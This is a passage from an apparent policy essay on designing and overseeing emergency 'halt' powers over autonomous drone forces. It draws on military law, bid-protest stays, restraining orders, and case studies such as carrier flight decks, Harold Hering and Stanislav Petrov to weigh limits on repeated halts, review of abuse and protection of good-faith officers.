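The judges called the practice a fraud on the constitution, but they allowed an exception when the legislature had too much business, or too short a session, to pass the law itself. A similar exception for halts would allow a repeat when the ratifier had no real chance to answer. It would protect an honest officer whose general was out of contact, but it would also let an enemy prolong a false halt by jamming the general's communications.

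Bihar soon began reissuing ordinances again. In 1989, it took control of 429 private Sanskrit schools by ordinance, and it kept control through further ordinances, the last of which expired on April 30, 1992, according to an earlier Supreme Court of India judgment in the dispute. In *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar* (2017), almost 25 years after the last ordinance expired, the majority of a seven-judge bench again condemned reissuing as a fraud on the constitution. A limit on chained halts would be useless during the halts if it depended on a later ruling, so the machines or the command post must enforce it.

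### Five ways to limit repetition

Suppose a halt for an outdated target list starts at 12:00 and lapses at 17:00. At 18:00, an officer discovers a new fault: the drones are mistaking ambulances for army trucks. A good limit would stop ten colluders from keeping the force idle for days but still let this officer halt it. The table shows how five rules, each used alone, would perform if no superior answers. The numbers in the rules are invented.

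| Rule | Most that ten colluding holders can pause the force | A justified halt it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One halt per holder | 50 hours | The ambulance fault, if the officer who sees it also called the first halt |
| One halt per set of facts | No limit, if they keep inventing new faults | A halt at 17:01 because the target list is still wrong |
| Ten paused hours a week | 10 hours a week | The ambulance fault, if an earlier false halt has used the other five hours |
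| Five-hour wait after each lapse | Half the time, indefinitely | The ambulance fault, until 22:00 |
| One more signature for each further halt, with each holder signing only once | 20 hours | The ambulance fault, if only one officer can see it |

Allowing one halt per holder is the easiest rule to enforce. Lido's GateSeal committee, for example, could pause only once. The rule limits a single saboteur to five hours, but it also means the most observant people are the first to lose their power to halt the force. An officer who has correctly used a halt can only watch the next fault or persuade someone else to act. Any superior who answers should therefore be able to restore a holder's power, as Optimism's Guardian can.

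The rule of one halt per set of facts follows the Italian judgment most closely. It lets the officer act on the ambulances, because that fault is new. But a drone can't judge whether two faults are different, and the person who could judge may be the ratifier who hasn't responded. The command post could require a fault code with each order and reject repeated codes, but colluders would pick another code. Only punishment afterwards could discourage them. The rule also blocks the second halt that honest witnesses are most likely to want, because only the time has changed by 17:01.

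A weekly cap is the only one of the five rules that firmly limits the total however many holders collude. All holders share the allowance, so one person's mistake leaves the others with less. An enemy could provoke two false halts, wait for them to lapse and then corrupt the target list, and nobody could stop the drones until the following week. Separate caps for each area would limit the damage if a halt in one area did not count against the others.

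A waiting period is the worst rule for the officer who sees the ambulances, because the drones can go on attacking them for four hours. It guarantees commanders some time with working weapons, which might be enough to fight off an attack, but it also lets an enemy know exactly when nobody can halt the force. If each halt and each waiting period lasts five hours, ten holders who may each call one halt would need 95 hours to use all 50 hours of halts.

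Requiring more signatures for each further halt resembles Ackerman's rising majorities, except that it applies to the people who start halts. If each person may sign only once, ten colluders can call four halts, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. All 200 holders could call 19 halts, lasting 95 hours instead of 1,000 hours. But if people may sign more than once, ten colluders can call ten halts and reach 50 hours again. The rule also makes it harder to stop a force with a real fault, because one witness may not be able to find others willing to sign.

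Another possibility is to shorten each further halt instead of blocking it. If the first lasts five hours and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the total can never reach ten hours, however many people collude:

5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … < 10

The officer who sees the ambulances could act alone at 18:00 and stop the drones until 20:30. The fifth halt would last only about 19 minutes, too short for a ratifier who takes two hours to answer. Halts would have to return to their full length after a quiet period, perhaps a week, or when a superior restored it. Only arithmetic supports this design. An enemy could still provoke false halts to shorten the next justified one.

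## Reviewing halts and punishing abuse

A limit on chained halts restricts honest officers and saboteurs alike. To treat them differently, a military has to find out afterwards why each halt-holder acted. At the rates used earlier, the hypothetical force would have about three halts a year, few enough to review each one thoroughly.

### The steps of a review

Suppose an officer halts the drones at 12:00 because their target list looks out of date, and the halt lapses at 17:00 without confirmation. Neither the person who could have confirmed the halt nor anyone who gave the orders it interrupted should review it, because the review also covers their conduct.

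The review starts with preserving the records. As soon as the halt begins, the command post should copy its logs to an office outside the chain of command. The logs should include what the officer's screen showed and every message to or from the ratifier. A general who ignored the notice has as much reason to destroy these records as an officer who lied. The drones' logs will arrive later, and some will be missing.

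The reviewer then asks the officer for a full account, if possible before the officer learns what the technicians found, and compares it with the short reason the officer sent during the halt. If the reviewer suspects the officer of a crime, American military law requires the reviewer to warn the officer of the right to silence before asking any questions. The officer may then refuse to answer, so the review must be able to proceed without the officer's help.

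Next, the reviewer reconstructs what the officer could have known at noon, what checks were available and how long they would have taken. If a strike was one minute away and confirming the list's date took ten minutes, halting first was reasonable. A message that reached the command post at 12:20 is irrelevant to the officer's decision, though it may be relevant to the ratifier's.

The reviewer can then put the halt in a category and publish whatever is safe to release. A regular report might give the number of halts in each category and how often the ratifier failed to answer. But with only three halts a year, readers could identify an officer from the counts alone, and an enemy would learn from response times how long the force might stay idle. Legislators could receive the full findings in secret, and the public report could combine figures from several years.

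### Four categories

| Category | What it means | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | A fully informed reviewer would have wanted the halt | The list was out of date | The list and the technicians' findings |
| Good-faith but wrong | The belief was honest and reasonable | A display fault put an old date on a current list | A recording of the display, and colleagues who read it the same way |
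| Careless | The belief was honest but unreasonable | The officer misread a correct date and had ten minutes to check it | The correct display and a quick check that the officer skipped |
| Abusive | The officer knew the stated reason was false, or used the power for a purpose it does not serve | The officer knew the list was current and wanted to stop the campaign | Messages that show the officer's knowledge or purpose |

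A halt can fall into more than one category, because "justified" describes only the situation, while the other three also describe the officer. An officer might invent a fault and happen to stop the drones just before a real one does harm. The reviewer should record that halt as both justified and abusive, because the officer may lie again.

Carelessness and abuse are the hardest to tell apart, because a careless officer and a lying one can give the same false reason for a halt. One misread date is weak evidence of a lie, but three, each while the general was on a long flight, are much stronger evidence. An officer's opposition to the campaign doesn't prove abuse, since someone who thinks a campaign unwise can still find a real fault in its data.

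### Hindsight bias and the meaning of a lapse

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it was too small to justify a city taking further precautions. Another group judged similar evidence knowing that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking those precautions. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

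This bias could distort a review in either direction. If an enemy attacks while the air defenses are paused, the officer who paused them will look reckless, even if nobody could have foreseen the attack. If technicians find a deadly fault, an officer who paused the defenses on a careless guess will seem to have shown good judgment.

Since warnings may not help, hiding the outcome would be safer. The reviewer could give ten officers from other units the record up to 12:00, mixed in with records from drills, and ask whether they would have called a halt. If four would have, the decision is hard to call unreasonable. There is no known public test of this method for military halts, and it would fail if the halt had already been in the news.

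A lapse does not prove that a halt was abusive. Suppose 1% of halts are abusive, every abusive halt lapses, and half of all other halts lapse too. A lapse then raises the chance that a halt was abusive from 1% to only about 2%. Treating a lapse as proof would also let a hostile superior get a subordinate found guilty by not confirming the halt. Confirmation does not clear the officer who ordered the halt, because the higher authority may have continued it for a different reason.

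### Offenses under American military law

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the main American military criminal law, contains several offenses that a halt might involve. No known case has applied them to someone who halted an automated force, so the analysis below is based on the law's text.

Article 90 punishes willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer's lawful command, with penalties up to death in wartime. Prosecutors must prove that the accused knew of the command and deliberately defied it. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations, and dereliction of duty, which can result from neglect. If a general orders drones to keep attacking until 18:00 and a captain with no legal power to halt them stops them at noon, the captain has probably disobeyed the general's command. A careless halt that defies no order seems closer to dereliction.

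A lawful halt power would give the captain a defense against a charge of disobedience, provided the law stated that ordinary mission orders do not suspend the power. Otherwise, commanders could suspend it in every order they gave. Once a superior had canceled a halt, halting again on the same ground could count as disobedience. If the law also made halting a duty, an officer who saw a fault and did nothing could be guilty of dereliction. This would encourage hesitant officers to act, but others might fear punishment both for halting wrongly and for failing to halt.

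Mutiny under Article 94, which carries a maximum penalty of death, requires an intent to usurp or override lawful military authority. The accused must also have either refused orders or duty together with someone else, or created violence or a disturbance. Two officers who jointly order a two-person halt do act together, but if the law gives them that power, using it honestly does not override lawful authority. Ten halt-holders who agree to order false halts one after another so that a general cannot fight would come much closer to mutiny.

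Article 99, on misbehavior before the enemy, is the most worrying for halt-holders. It also carries a maximum penalty of death, and it covers anyone in the armed forces who, through "disobedience, neglect, or intentional misconduct", endangers a unit they had a duty to defend. The article also punishes causing false alarms. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, prosecutors must show that the accused caused an alarm without reasonable or sufficient justification. They do not have to prove that the accused lied, so a careless halt might qualify if a court treated the halt order as an alarm.

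Whether someone is "before the enemy" depends on their part in the fighting, not on their distance from it. The manual's example is an antiaircraft crew miles behind the lines, waiting for an attack. An officer who paused air defenses from a distant operations center might be in the same position. A law that creates a halt power should therefore specify whether a halt order counts as an alarm and set a much lower maximum penalty for carelessness.

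The simplest charge for deliberate abuse might be making a false official statement under Article 107. Prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew the stated reason for the halt was false and meant to deceive, but not that the officer meant to usurp authority. Article 99 applies only to members of the armed forces, and the military code does not cover most civilian officials. If civilians could call halts, Congress would probably need to create a separate offense for them.

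### How large the penalty should be

A penalty deters abuse only if the expected punishment is greater than the gain. If abuse is worth *G* to the officer, the penalty is *F* and the chance of punishment is *s*, then *sF* must exceed *G*. But reviewers sometimes punish honest errors too. Suppose they do so with probability *r*, and an honest officer values stopping a possible disaster at *B*. The chance that a halt is false is again 1 − *q*. The officer will call the halt only if *B* is greater than (1 − *q*)*rF*. A penalty that deters abuse without silencing honest officers must therefore satisfy:

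*G* / *s* < *F* < *B* / ((1 − *q*)*r*)

With invented values of 10 for *G*, 0.3 for *s*, 3 for *B*, 0.2 for *q* and 0.05 for *r*, the penalty has to be between about 33 and 75. If reviewers punish 15% of honest errors instead of 5%, the upper limit falls to 25, and no penalty can both deter abuse and keep honest officers willing to order halts. The only solution then is to make reviews more accurate, because a harsher penalty would discourage more honest officers and a milder one would deter less abuse.

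Fear of punishment could do more harm than the abuse it prevents. In the earlier example, five officers see a real problem and each acts with probability 0.3, which gives an 83% chance of a halt. If harsher penalties cut each officer's probability to 0.2, the chance falls to 67%. With one real problem a year and a loss of 1,000 from each missed halt, the change adds an average loss of 160 a year. A needless five-hour halt causes a loss of 50 at the ordinary rate of 10 an hour. The harsher penalties would therefore be worthwhile only if they prevented more than three such halts a year, but only 2.4 false halts of any kind are expected annually.

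In combat, where each idle hour causes a loss of 100, preventing one abusive halt every three years would be enough. This supports keeping severe penalties for proven abuse in combat, but not for carelessness on a peacetime patrol.

Penalties will barely affect an officer who plans to join the enemy before anyone reads the logs, or who expects to die in the attack. The law already allows the death penalty for several of these offenses. If the chance of punishment is 1%, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter the offense, and a defector's gain may be very large. Someone who uses a stolen credential leaves its owner's name on the order, so a hasty court might punish the victim.

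Punishment won't deter some people, so the window has to limit the harm they can do. With a five-hour window, someone using one stolen credential can halt the force for at most five hours. If a superior can cancel the halt and takes two hours on average to answer, the halt will last about 1.8 hours on average, which may still be long enough for an attack.

### Bid protests as an easy stop

A company that loses a competition for a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests*, a protest may trigger an automatic stay, which blocks the award or the work until the protest is over. GAO must decide within 100 days.

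The purchasing agency can override the stay, much as a superior can cancel a halt early, but a company can challenge the override in court. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* describes how a federal law enforcement training center overrode a stay because it needed housing for 500 more trainees a day. The court upheld the override, finding that the center had considered the alternatives and the consequences of delay. No recent public count of overrides is known, so it is hard to tell how often agencies find a stay intolerable.

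Unlike a halt, which can end because nobody answered, a stay ends with a decision. GAO reported in November 2026 that it had met the 100-day limit for every protest in fiscal year 2026, except those whose deadlines it had extended because of a government shutdown. The shutdown stopped GAO's protest work for 43 days while 249 cases were open, and GAO extended deadlines by up to 43 days. A stay could therefore have lasted 143 days, much as the Easter break extended the 28-day limit on England's lockdown rules.

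Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Share of decided cases that GAO upheld | Share in which the protester got some relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 14% | 52% |

The last column is much higher because it includes cases in which the agency agreed to correct something before GAO ruled. In 2025, GAO decided only 380 cases on their merits and upheld 53. An agency may make a correction just to get the contract moving, so the 52% probably overstates how often companies found a real error. Still, one would expect lower figures if most companies were filing baseless protests to cause delay.

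Defense protests are also rare. GAO told Congress that companies protest about 1.5% of defense procurements. Defense protests fell from 1,316 in 2018 to 796 in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop*.

*Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (2018), by the research organization RAND, reached a similar conclusion. It found that companies protested less than 0.3% of defense contracts between 2008 and 2016, a lower share than GAO's, presumably because RAND counted contracts differently. Protests rose over those years, but the share that brought some relief stayed at around 40%, when it should have fallen if the increase had come mainly from meritless filings. RAND also found that defense officials and companies disagreed sharply about protests. Officials complained of weak allegations, while companies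 valued the check on unfair awards.

It is unclear why protests have since declined. Covington's *GAO’s Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the drop in 2025 mainly to fewer contract awards. Better explanations to losing bidders may have contributed to the longer decline. A law passed for fiscal 2018 let companies that lost bids for defense contracts ask questions and required the department to respond. The share of protests that involved defense contracts then fell from 50.5% in 2018 to 44.2% in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for ‘loser pays’ reforms* (2025). A military might similarly prevent some needless halts by telling the people who can halt its drones what the drones are about to do and why.

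These figures are only modest evidence about halts. A company needs time to prepare a protest and often pays lawyers, but an officer can call a halt in seconds. An officer might also call a halt to help an enemy win a battle, a motive that companies filing protests don't have. Still, the figures show that many people can hold a power to stop something without most of them abusing it, at least where an outside reviewer rules quickly on every case.

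### The dispute over penalties for weak protests

The company that holds the existing contract often has the most to gain from a stay, because the government may have to keep paying it to continue the work while the protest is pending. Congress therefore asked GAO to propose a way to make losing protesters pay the costs they cause.

A GAO lawyer testified in July 2025 that the office was neutral on making losers pay for failed bid protests and that its existing powers were sufficient (GAO, *Bid Protest Reform*, 2025). GAO could not calculate what protests cost because the Defense Department does not record the figures. The department thought collecting them would cost more than it was worth. It also told GAO that it opposed making losers pay, according to Washington Technology's *GAO pushes back on making losers pay for failed bid protests* (2025). A military that wanted to set sensible penalties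 for false halts would need to record the harm from each one.

Hegseth nevertheless supported a narrower penalty, which would take back profit from incumbents whose protests GAO dismissed as legally or factually insufficient. The House's first version of the 2026 defense policy law would have required something similar, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*. The final law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, is milder. *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA* (Harrison, 2026) explains that the law requires the department to write rules for withholding up to 5% of what it pays an incumbent for work during the protest. The company forfeits the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis, not simply for losing.

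This distinguishes good-faith errors from careless or abusive ones, and would be a good model for halts. But the penalty may be too small to stop a determined incumbent. Suppose the government pays a company $30 million during a protest, and the company earns a 10% profit, or $3 million. It can forfeit at most $1.5 million, so it still profits from the delay before legal costs, even if forfeiture is certain.

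Bartolanzo and Dolman argue in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that the same penalty could disproportionately discourage legitimate protests. The government can withhold money while the case is pending, so even a company with a good argument may run short of cash, and Harrison notes that the law leaves open how quickly the company would get the money back. A small company with little cash may give up a strong case while a large one pursues a weak case. Similarly, among halt-holders, a junior officer has more to fear from an investigation than a general does.

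Companies can also avoid the penalty by protesting at the Court of Federal Claims, where the rule does not apply. In Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025), the lawyer Stephen Bacon predicts that more of them may do so. An officer who feared the penalty for a formal halt might likewise stop the drones by reporting an invented maintenance problem. That would leave no formal halt to review, so the penalties should apply to any deliberate false report that stops the force.

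### Security for restraining orders

American courts also discourage needless stops by making the person who wants one put up money first. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order in an emergency without hearing the other side. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period, so it closely resembles a lapsing halt.

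The rule calls for the person who seeks the order to give security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrongful. Judges often set a small amount or none at all in cases that affect the public interest, and the federal government never has to give security. In March 2025, President Trump told agencies to request security from people seeking such orders against the government, arguing that this would deter frivolous lawsuits. As with bid protests, requiring a large security could also stop people with strong cases but little money.

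Security differs from a punishment because even an honest person can lose it. But before the order takes effect, the person usually knows the most they can lose. In 1983, the Supreme Court noted that the victim of a wrongful order has no claim for damages without a bond, which is a formal promise to pay.

Requiring officers to put up money as security for a military halt would work poorly. No officer could pay for the harm from five hours without air defenses, and rich officers would be freer to halt the force than poor ones. The military could instead suspend the officer's power to call another halt until a reviewer had first looked at the case, perhaps within a day. This would be a small burden on an honest officer and would stop a dishonest one from immediately repeating the abuse. But it has the same drawback as allowing each holder only one halt, since the suspended officer may be the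 only one to see the next real fault.

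## Protecting people who halt in good faith

Penalties meant for dishonest officers can also make honest ones afraid to call a halt. A military can reduce that fear by promising not to punish anyone who halts the machines on an honest and reasonable belief, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Sailors on the flight decks of American aircraft carriers worked under a similar promise in the 1980s.

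### The carrier flight deck

The best military evidence comes from *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), a study of why aircraft carriers have so few serious accidents. It found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck had the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticize the decision, but they did not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

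The rule exists because things happen too fast on a flight deck for anyone to appeal up the chain of command. It both authorizes and obliges a sailor who sees a danger to stop the launch, so the sailor can tell an angry officer that keeping quiet would have broken the rule.

The three researchers, all civilian academics, followed the carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise* under a total of four captains. They watched the crews train off California and cross the Pacific to the South China Sea, and one observed the first sea trials of a third ship. They described their findings as preliminary. The article has no data on how often sailors suspended operations, how many of those stops were needless, or whether sailors who stopped a launch by mistake later got worse evaluations. The promise of no penalty is therefore a custom of the crews that the researchers learned about but did not measure.

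The ships were not at war, and Rochlin and colleagues accept that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. The danger on a flight deck is also visible and shared. A sailor who sees a jet about to hit a fuel hose may be standing next to it, and a dozen others can see it too. An officer watching drones on a screen hundreds of miles away is in no danger, and may be the only person who has noticed that the target list is wrong. Few people on the deck would resent a stop that might have saved their lives, but a distant commander whose attack has failed might well resent a halt.

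Still, the carriers show that this kind of protection doesn't depend on officers and sailors knowing one another well. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months, and half the officers leave each year, so newcomers have to learn the rule through constant training. In an automated force, too, a halt-holder might never have met the general who reviews the halt.

Rochlin and colleagues also noticed that the Navy as a whole was reluctant to admit that a ship wasn't ready until the situation was already bad. The Navy lets a young sailor stop one launch, but it may find it much harder to accept a stop that affects a whole mission, and a halt of 5,000 machines is closer to stopping a mission.

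### Harold Hering's question

Officers who raised doubts in nuclear forces fared much worse. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force rescue pilot who had served in Vietnam, was training in California to launch Minuteman missiles. He wanted to know what checks existed on the president, so that a crew could be sure a launch order was lawful.

Hering gave his account in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017). The instructor asked him to put the question in writing, and the Air Force took him out of the course about six days before graduation. Superiors told him he had no need to know the answer. He asked for another job, but the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, ended his flight status and withdrew his top secret clearance. It ordered him to retire after his appeals failed. The appeals took two years, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

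Accounts differ on what Hering would have done with a real launch order. He wrote in his letter that he would turn the key, but with "a conflict of conscience". A head of the Strategic Air Command who examined the record claimed that each time Hering agreed to launch, he attached a condition, such as that he must think the order legal. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, attributes Hering's removal to his persistent questioning and his dissatisfaction with the answers. Wellerstein, a historian, had Hering's journal from 1973 but was still seeking the Air Force's account, so much of the public account rests on Hering's own word.

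Hering never stopped anything, so his case is only indirect evidence about halts. It mainly shows how a military can end a career without punishing anyone. The Air Force decided that Hering was unreliable and permanently disqualified him from work with nuclear weapons, without convicting him of an offense. A rule that only barred punishment for a mistaken halt would leave commanders free to do the same to a halt-holder. The protection would also have to cover clearances, flight status and judgments about reliability.

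### Stanislav Petrov and the logbook

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when its computers reported five American missile launches. Petrov told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the system's satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

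In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov put the odds that he was right at 50-50 and said that nobody would have criticized him for passing the alarm up the chain. Passing it on would therefore have been safer for his career but more dangerous for everyone else, and a halt-holder who is unsure may face the same choice.

Accounts of what happened to Petrov afterwards differ:

| Source | Consequence for Petrov |
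|---|---|
| BBC | A reprimand for mistakes in the logbook, not for the decision |
| Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* | A reprimand over the logbook but no punishment |
| Forden and colleagues | An investigation that Petrov thought was looking for a scapegoat |
| Smith (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov* | Criticism and eventual reassignment, largely because of the missing log |
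| National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* | Denied promotions, reassignment and early retirement |

There is good evidence that Petrov was criticized over the logbook. It is less certain that the decision ruined his career, because Smith also reports that he left the military to care for his wife, who had brain cancer.

Petrov explained that he couldn't write in the logbook because he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He was declining to confirm an attack, not ordering a halt, but an officer who orders a halt could face the same problem. Superiors who cannot punish a decision can usually find a mistake in the paperwork, especially when the officer had only minutes to act. Automatic logs would reduce this risk, and the protection should also cover small procedural mistakes made while calling a halt.

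Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence officer who made a similar choice, did much better. When Soviet forces began preparing for war during a NATO exercise in November 1983, he chose not to respond. According to Smith, the military praised Perroots, who later ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. All three men became famous because their cases were unusual, so those cases can't show how nuclear forces normally treat people who have doubts.

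### Five forms of protection

A law could protect halt-holders in several ways, and each has a gap that another can fill.

| Protection | What the halt-holder gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to halt | Can reply that the rules required the halt | May face punishment for failing to halt |
| Immunity from discipline | No punishment for an honest and reasonable mistake | A commander can call the officer unreliable instead |
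| Bar on reprisal | Also covers promotions, assignments and ratings | The officer may be unable to prove the commander's motive |
| Shifted burden of proof | The commander must prove that there was another reason | The remedy may come years too late |
| Confidential reporting | Superiors do not learn who raised the concern | It can't hide the sender of a halt order |

Suppose a captain halts the drones because a display fault put an old date on a current target list. The halt was a reasonable mistake, so immunity prevents a court-martial. A year later, the captain's commander recommends someone else for promotion. A bar on reprisal makes this illegal if the halt was the reason, but the commander will give a different one. The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof.

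### What American law protects

The main law for service members is section 1034 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* bars anyone from taking or threatening an unfavorable personnel action, or withholding a favorable one, in reprisal for a protected communication. The ban also applies if a superior only believes that the service member made or was preparing such a communication. Protected communications include those to members of Congress and inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs. They also include reports to the chain of command of what a service member reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety.

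The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* explains that an investigator under this law must decide whether reprisal is more likely than not. A finding of reprisal requires four things: the service member made or prepared a protected communication, or someone thought so; an unfavorable action followed; the responsible official knew or suspected that there had been a communication; and the official would not have taken the same action without it.

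A halt-holder is most exposed on the last question, whether the superior would have taken the same action without the report. Suppose the captain halts the drones at 12:00 and sends the general a notice that explains why. The notice may well be a protected communication, since it reports a danger to the chain of command. But the general can answer that the captain lost the job for stopping the drones in the middle of a battle, not for sending the notice. If that is true, the complaint fails. Congress could protect the halt itself by adding halt orders to the list of things that superiors may not punish, with an exception for abuse.

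Federal civilian employees have a stronger form of this protection. They need only show that their report contributed to the action against them. The agency then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 55% chance that the captain would have been denied promotion for poor ratings even without the report. A service member would lose that case because reprisal was not more likely than not, while a civilian would win it because 55% falls well short of clear and convincing.

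Employees of military contractors get the civilian standard too, so an engineer who reports a fault in the drones' software would have a better chance of proving reprisal than an officer who reports the same fault. This difference is hard to justify if the officer is the one expected to act on the fault.

### The record of the military law

The law is slow in practice. GAO reported in 2015 that the Defense Department inspector general had taken an average of 526 days to complete the military reprisal investigations it closed in the previous two fiscal years, almost three times the department's 180-day limit. An officer who waits that long can permanently lose a chance at promotion. The inspector general has usually upheld only a small minority of the complaints it closes. The figures alone don't show whether most complaints are weak or reprisal is hard to prove.

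Alleged reprisals can be small. The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2025) listed an investigation into an Army Reserve colonel's allegation that two officials had ended the colonel's support duties at an Army War College seminar in reprisal for communications with members of Congress. Losing even a minor assignment like that can be enough to warn other officers.

Preventing reprisals is one way to avoid long investigations into them. For a year after a halt, the military could require commanders to get approval from an officer outside the chain of command before demoting, transferring or giving a poor rating to the person who called it. This would burden commanders who have good reasons to act, but at about three halts a year the burden would be small. If the military also suspends an officer's power to call another halt until a first review, it should do so after every halt,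 so that the suspension doesn't look like a judgment on the officer.

### Section 8 of the HALO Act

The U.S. Senate bill on autonomous weapons would protect people who report concerns about military AI. Section 8 covers everyone who develops, assesses, deploys, operates or uses AI for military or intelligence purposes. They could report concerns about safety, privacy, civil liberties or breaches of the act to oversight officials, anonymously where appropriate.

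This could encourage engineers and operators to report faults before anyone has to call a halt. But section 8 has three weaknesses as protection for halt-holders. Like section 1034, it protects reports but not the halt itself. It directs the Secretary of Defense to update the protections he or she "considers appropriate", which leaves much to the discretion of the official in charge of the people under complaint. Its promise of confidentiality also excludes "significant misconduct", including violations of law. The drafters may have meant misconduct by the person who reports, but the wording could also remove confidentiality from reports about the most serious wrongdoing.

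Two other parts of the bill might help more. One would require each weapon system to record target data and its operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The other would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to keep a central collection of incidents, failures and unintended behavior. An officer accused of halting without reason could then point to earlier reports of the same fault.

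### Rules that protect the act of stopping

Some civilian rules go further than the military law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, federal regulators required offshore companies to give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Others must obey immediately. Work may restart once the person in overall charge decides that the danger is over or never existed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

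This rule is close to what a law on halts would need, although the stop doesn't lapse. Work on an oil rig can wait for the person in charge, who is on board. The rule also applies only to imminent danger, which would cover drones attacking an ambulance but perhaps not a target list that might cause a wrong strike tomorrow.

American workplace law protects a narrower act, refusing to do a dangerous job oneself. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), two workers had refused to walk on a wire screen above a factory floor after a colleague fell from it to his death. The Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects such refusals if the worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative and lacks the time to get help from regulators. The Court noted that a worker who acts unreasonably or in bad faith still risks dismissal. Lawmakers could use this established test as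 a model for defining "good faith" in military law, but a halt also stops other people's work, so a military may want to require more of the person who calls one.

### NASA's aviation reports

American aviation uses immunity to get information. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident about six weeks before, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting such incidents. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

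A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspension, though the FAA may still record that a violation took place. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA's own rules bar it from using them to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

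A military could offer similar terms to officers who can call halts. An officer who gave a full account within ten days would not be punished for a careless halt, unless it was abusive or the officer had called another careless one in the past five years. Even if the halt was false, the account would help technicians fix a misleading display. But the officer would need a guarantee that prosecutors could not use the account, because a service member suspected of a crime has a right to silence.

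Confidentiality is less useful for a halt, because the order has to carry the holder's name, but it could be very useful for people who saw a problem and did nothing. The 0.3 chance that a witness acts is only a guess, and halt records would not include those who stayed silent. Confidential reports from them could show how often people hold back and why, though some would be too ashamed to write one.

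### Whether people use the power to stop

Giving people permission to stop work doesn't mean they will. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop unsafe work. But in a survey by the consultants Lloyd's Register a few weeks before the explosion, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal, according to The New York Times. Fear doesn't fully explain the disaster, which killed 11 people. The crew had also run a pressure test that showed a problem with the well, and had talked themselves into a harmless explanation for the result.

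People also overestimate how willing they would be to resist. In a 1966 experiment led by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. The drug was a harmless fake. Twenty-one were about to give it when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

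A 1977 study by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result, with only two of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. The nurses knew the drug, which was real, and could talk to colleagues. Both experiments were small, and they tested whether nurses would carry out an order rather than whether they would stop someone else. Even so, the difference suggests that knowledge and a quick second opinion may matter as much as legal protection. A halt-holder should be able to ask a colleague on watch for advice without needing that colleague's consent to halt.

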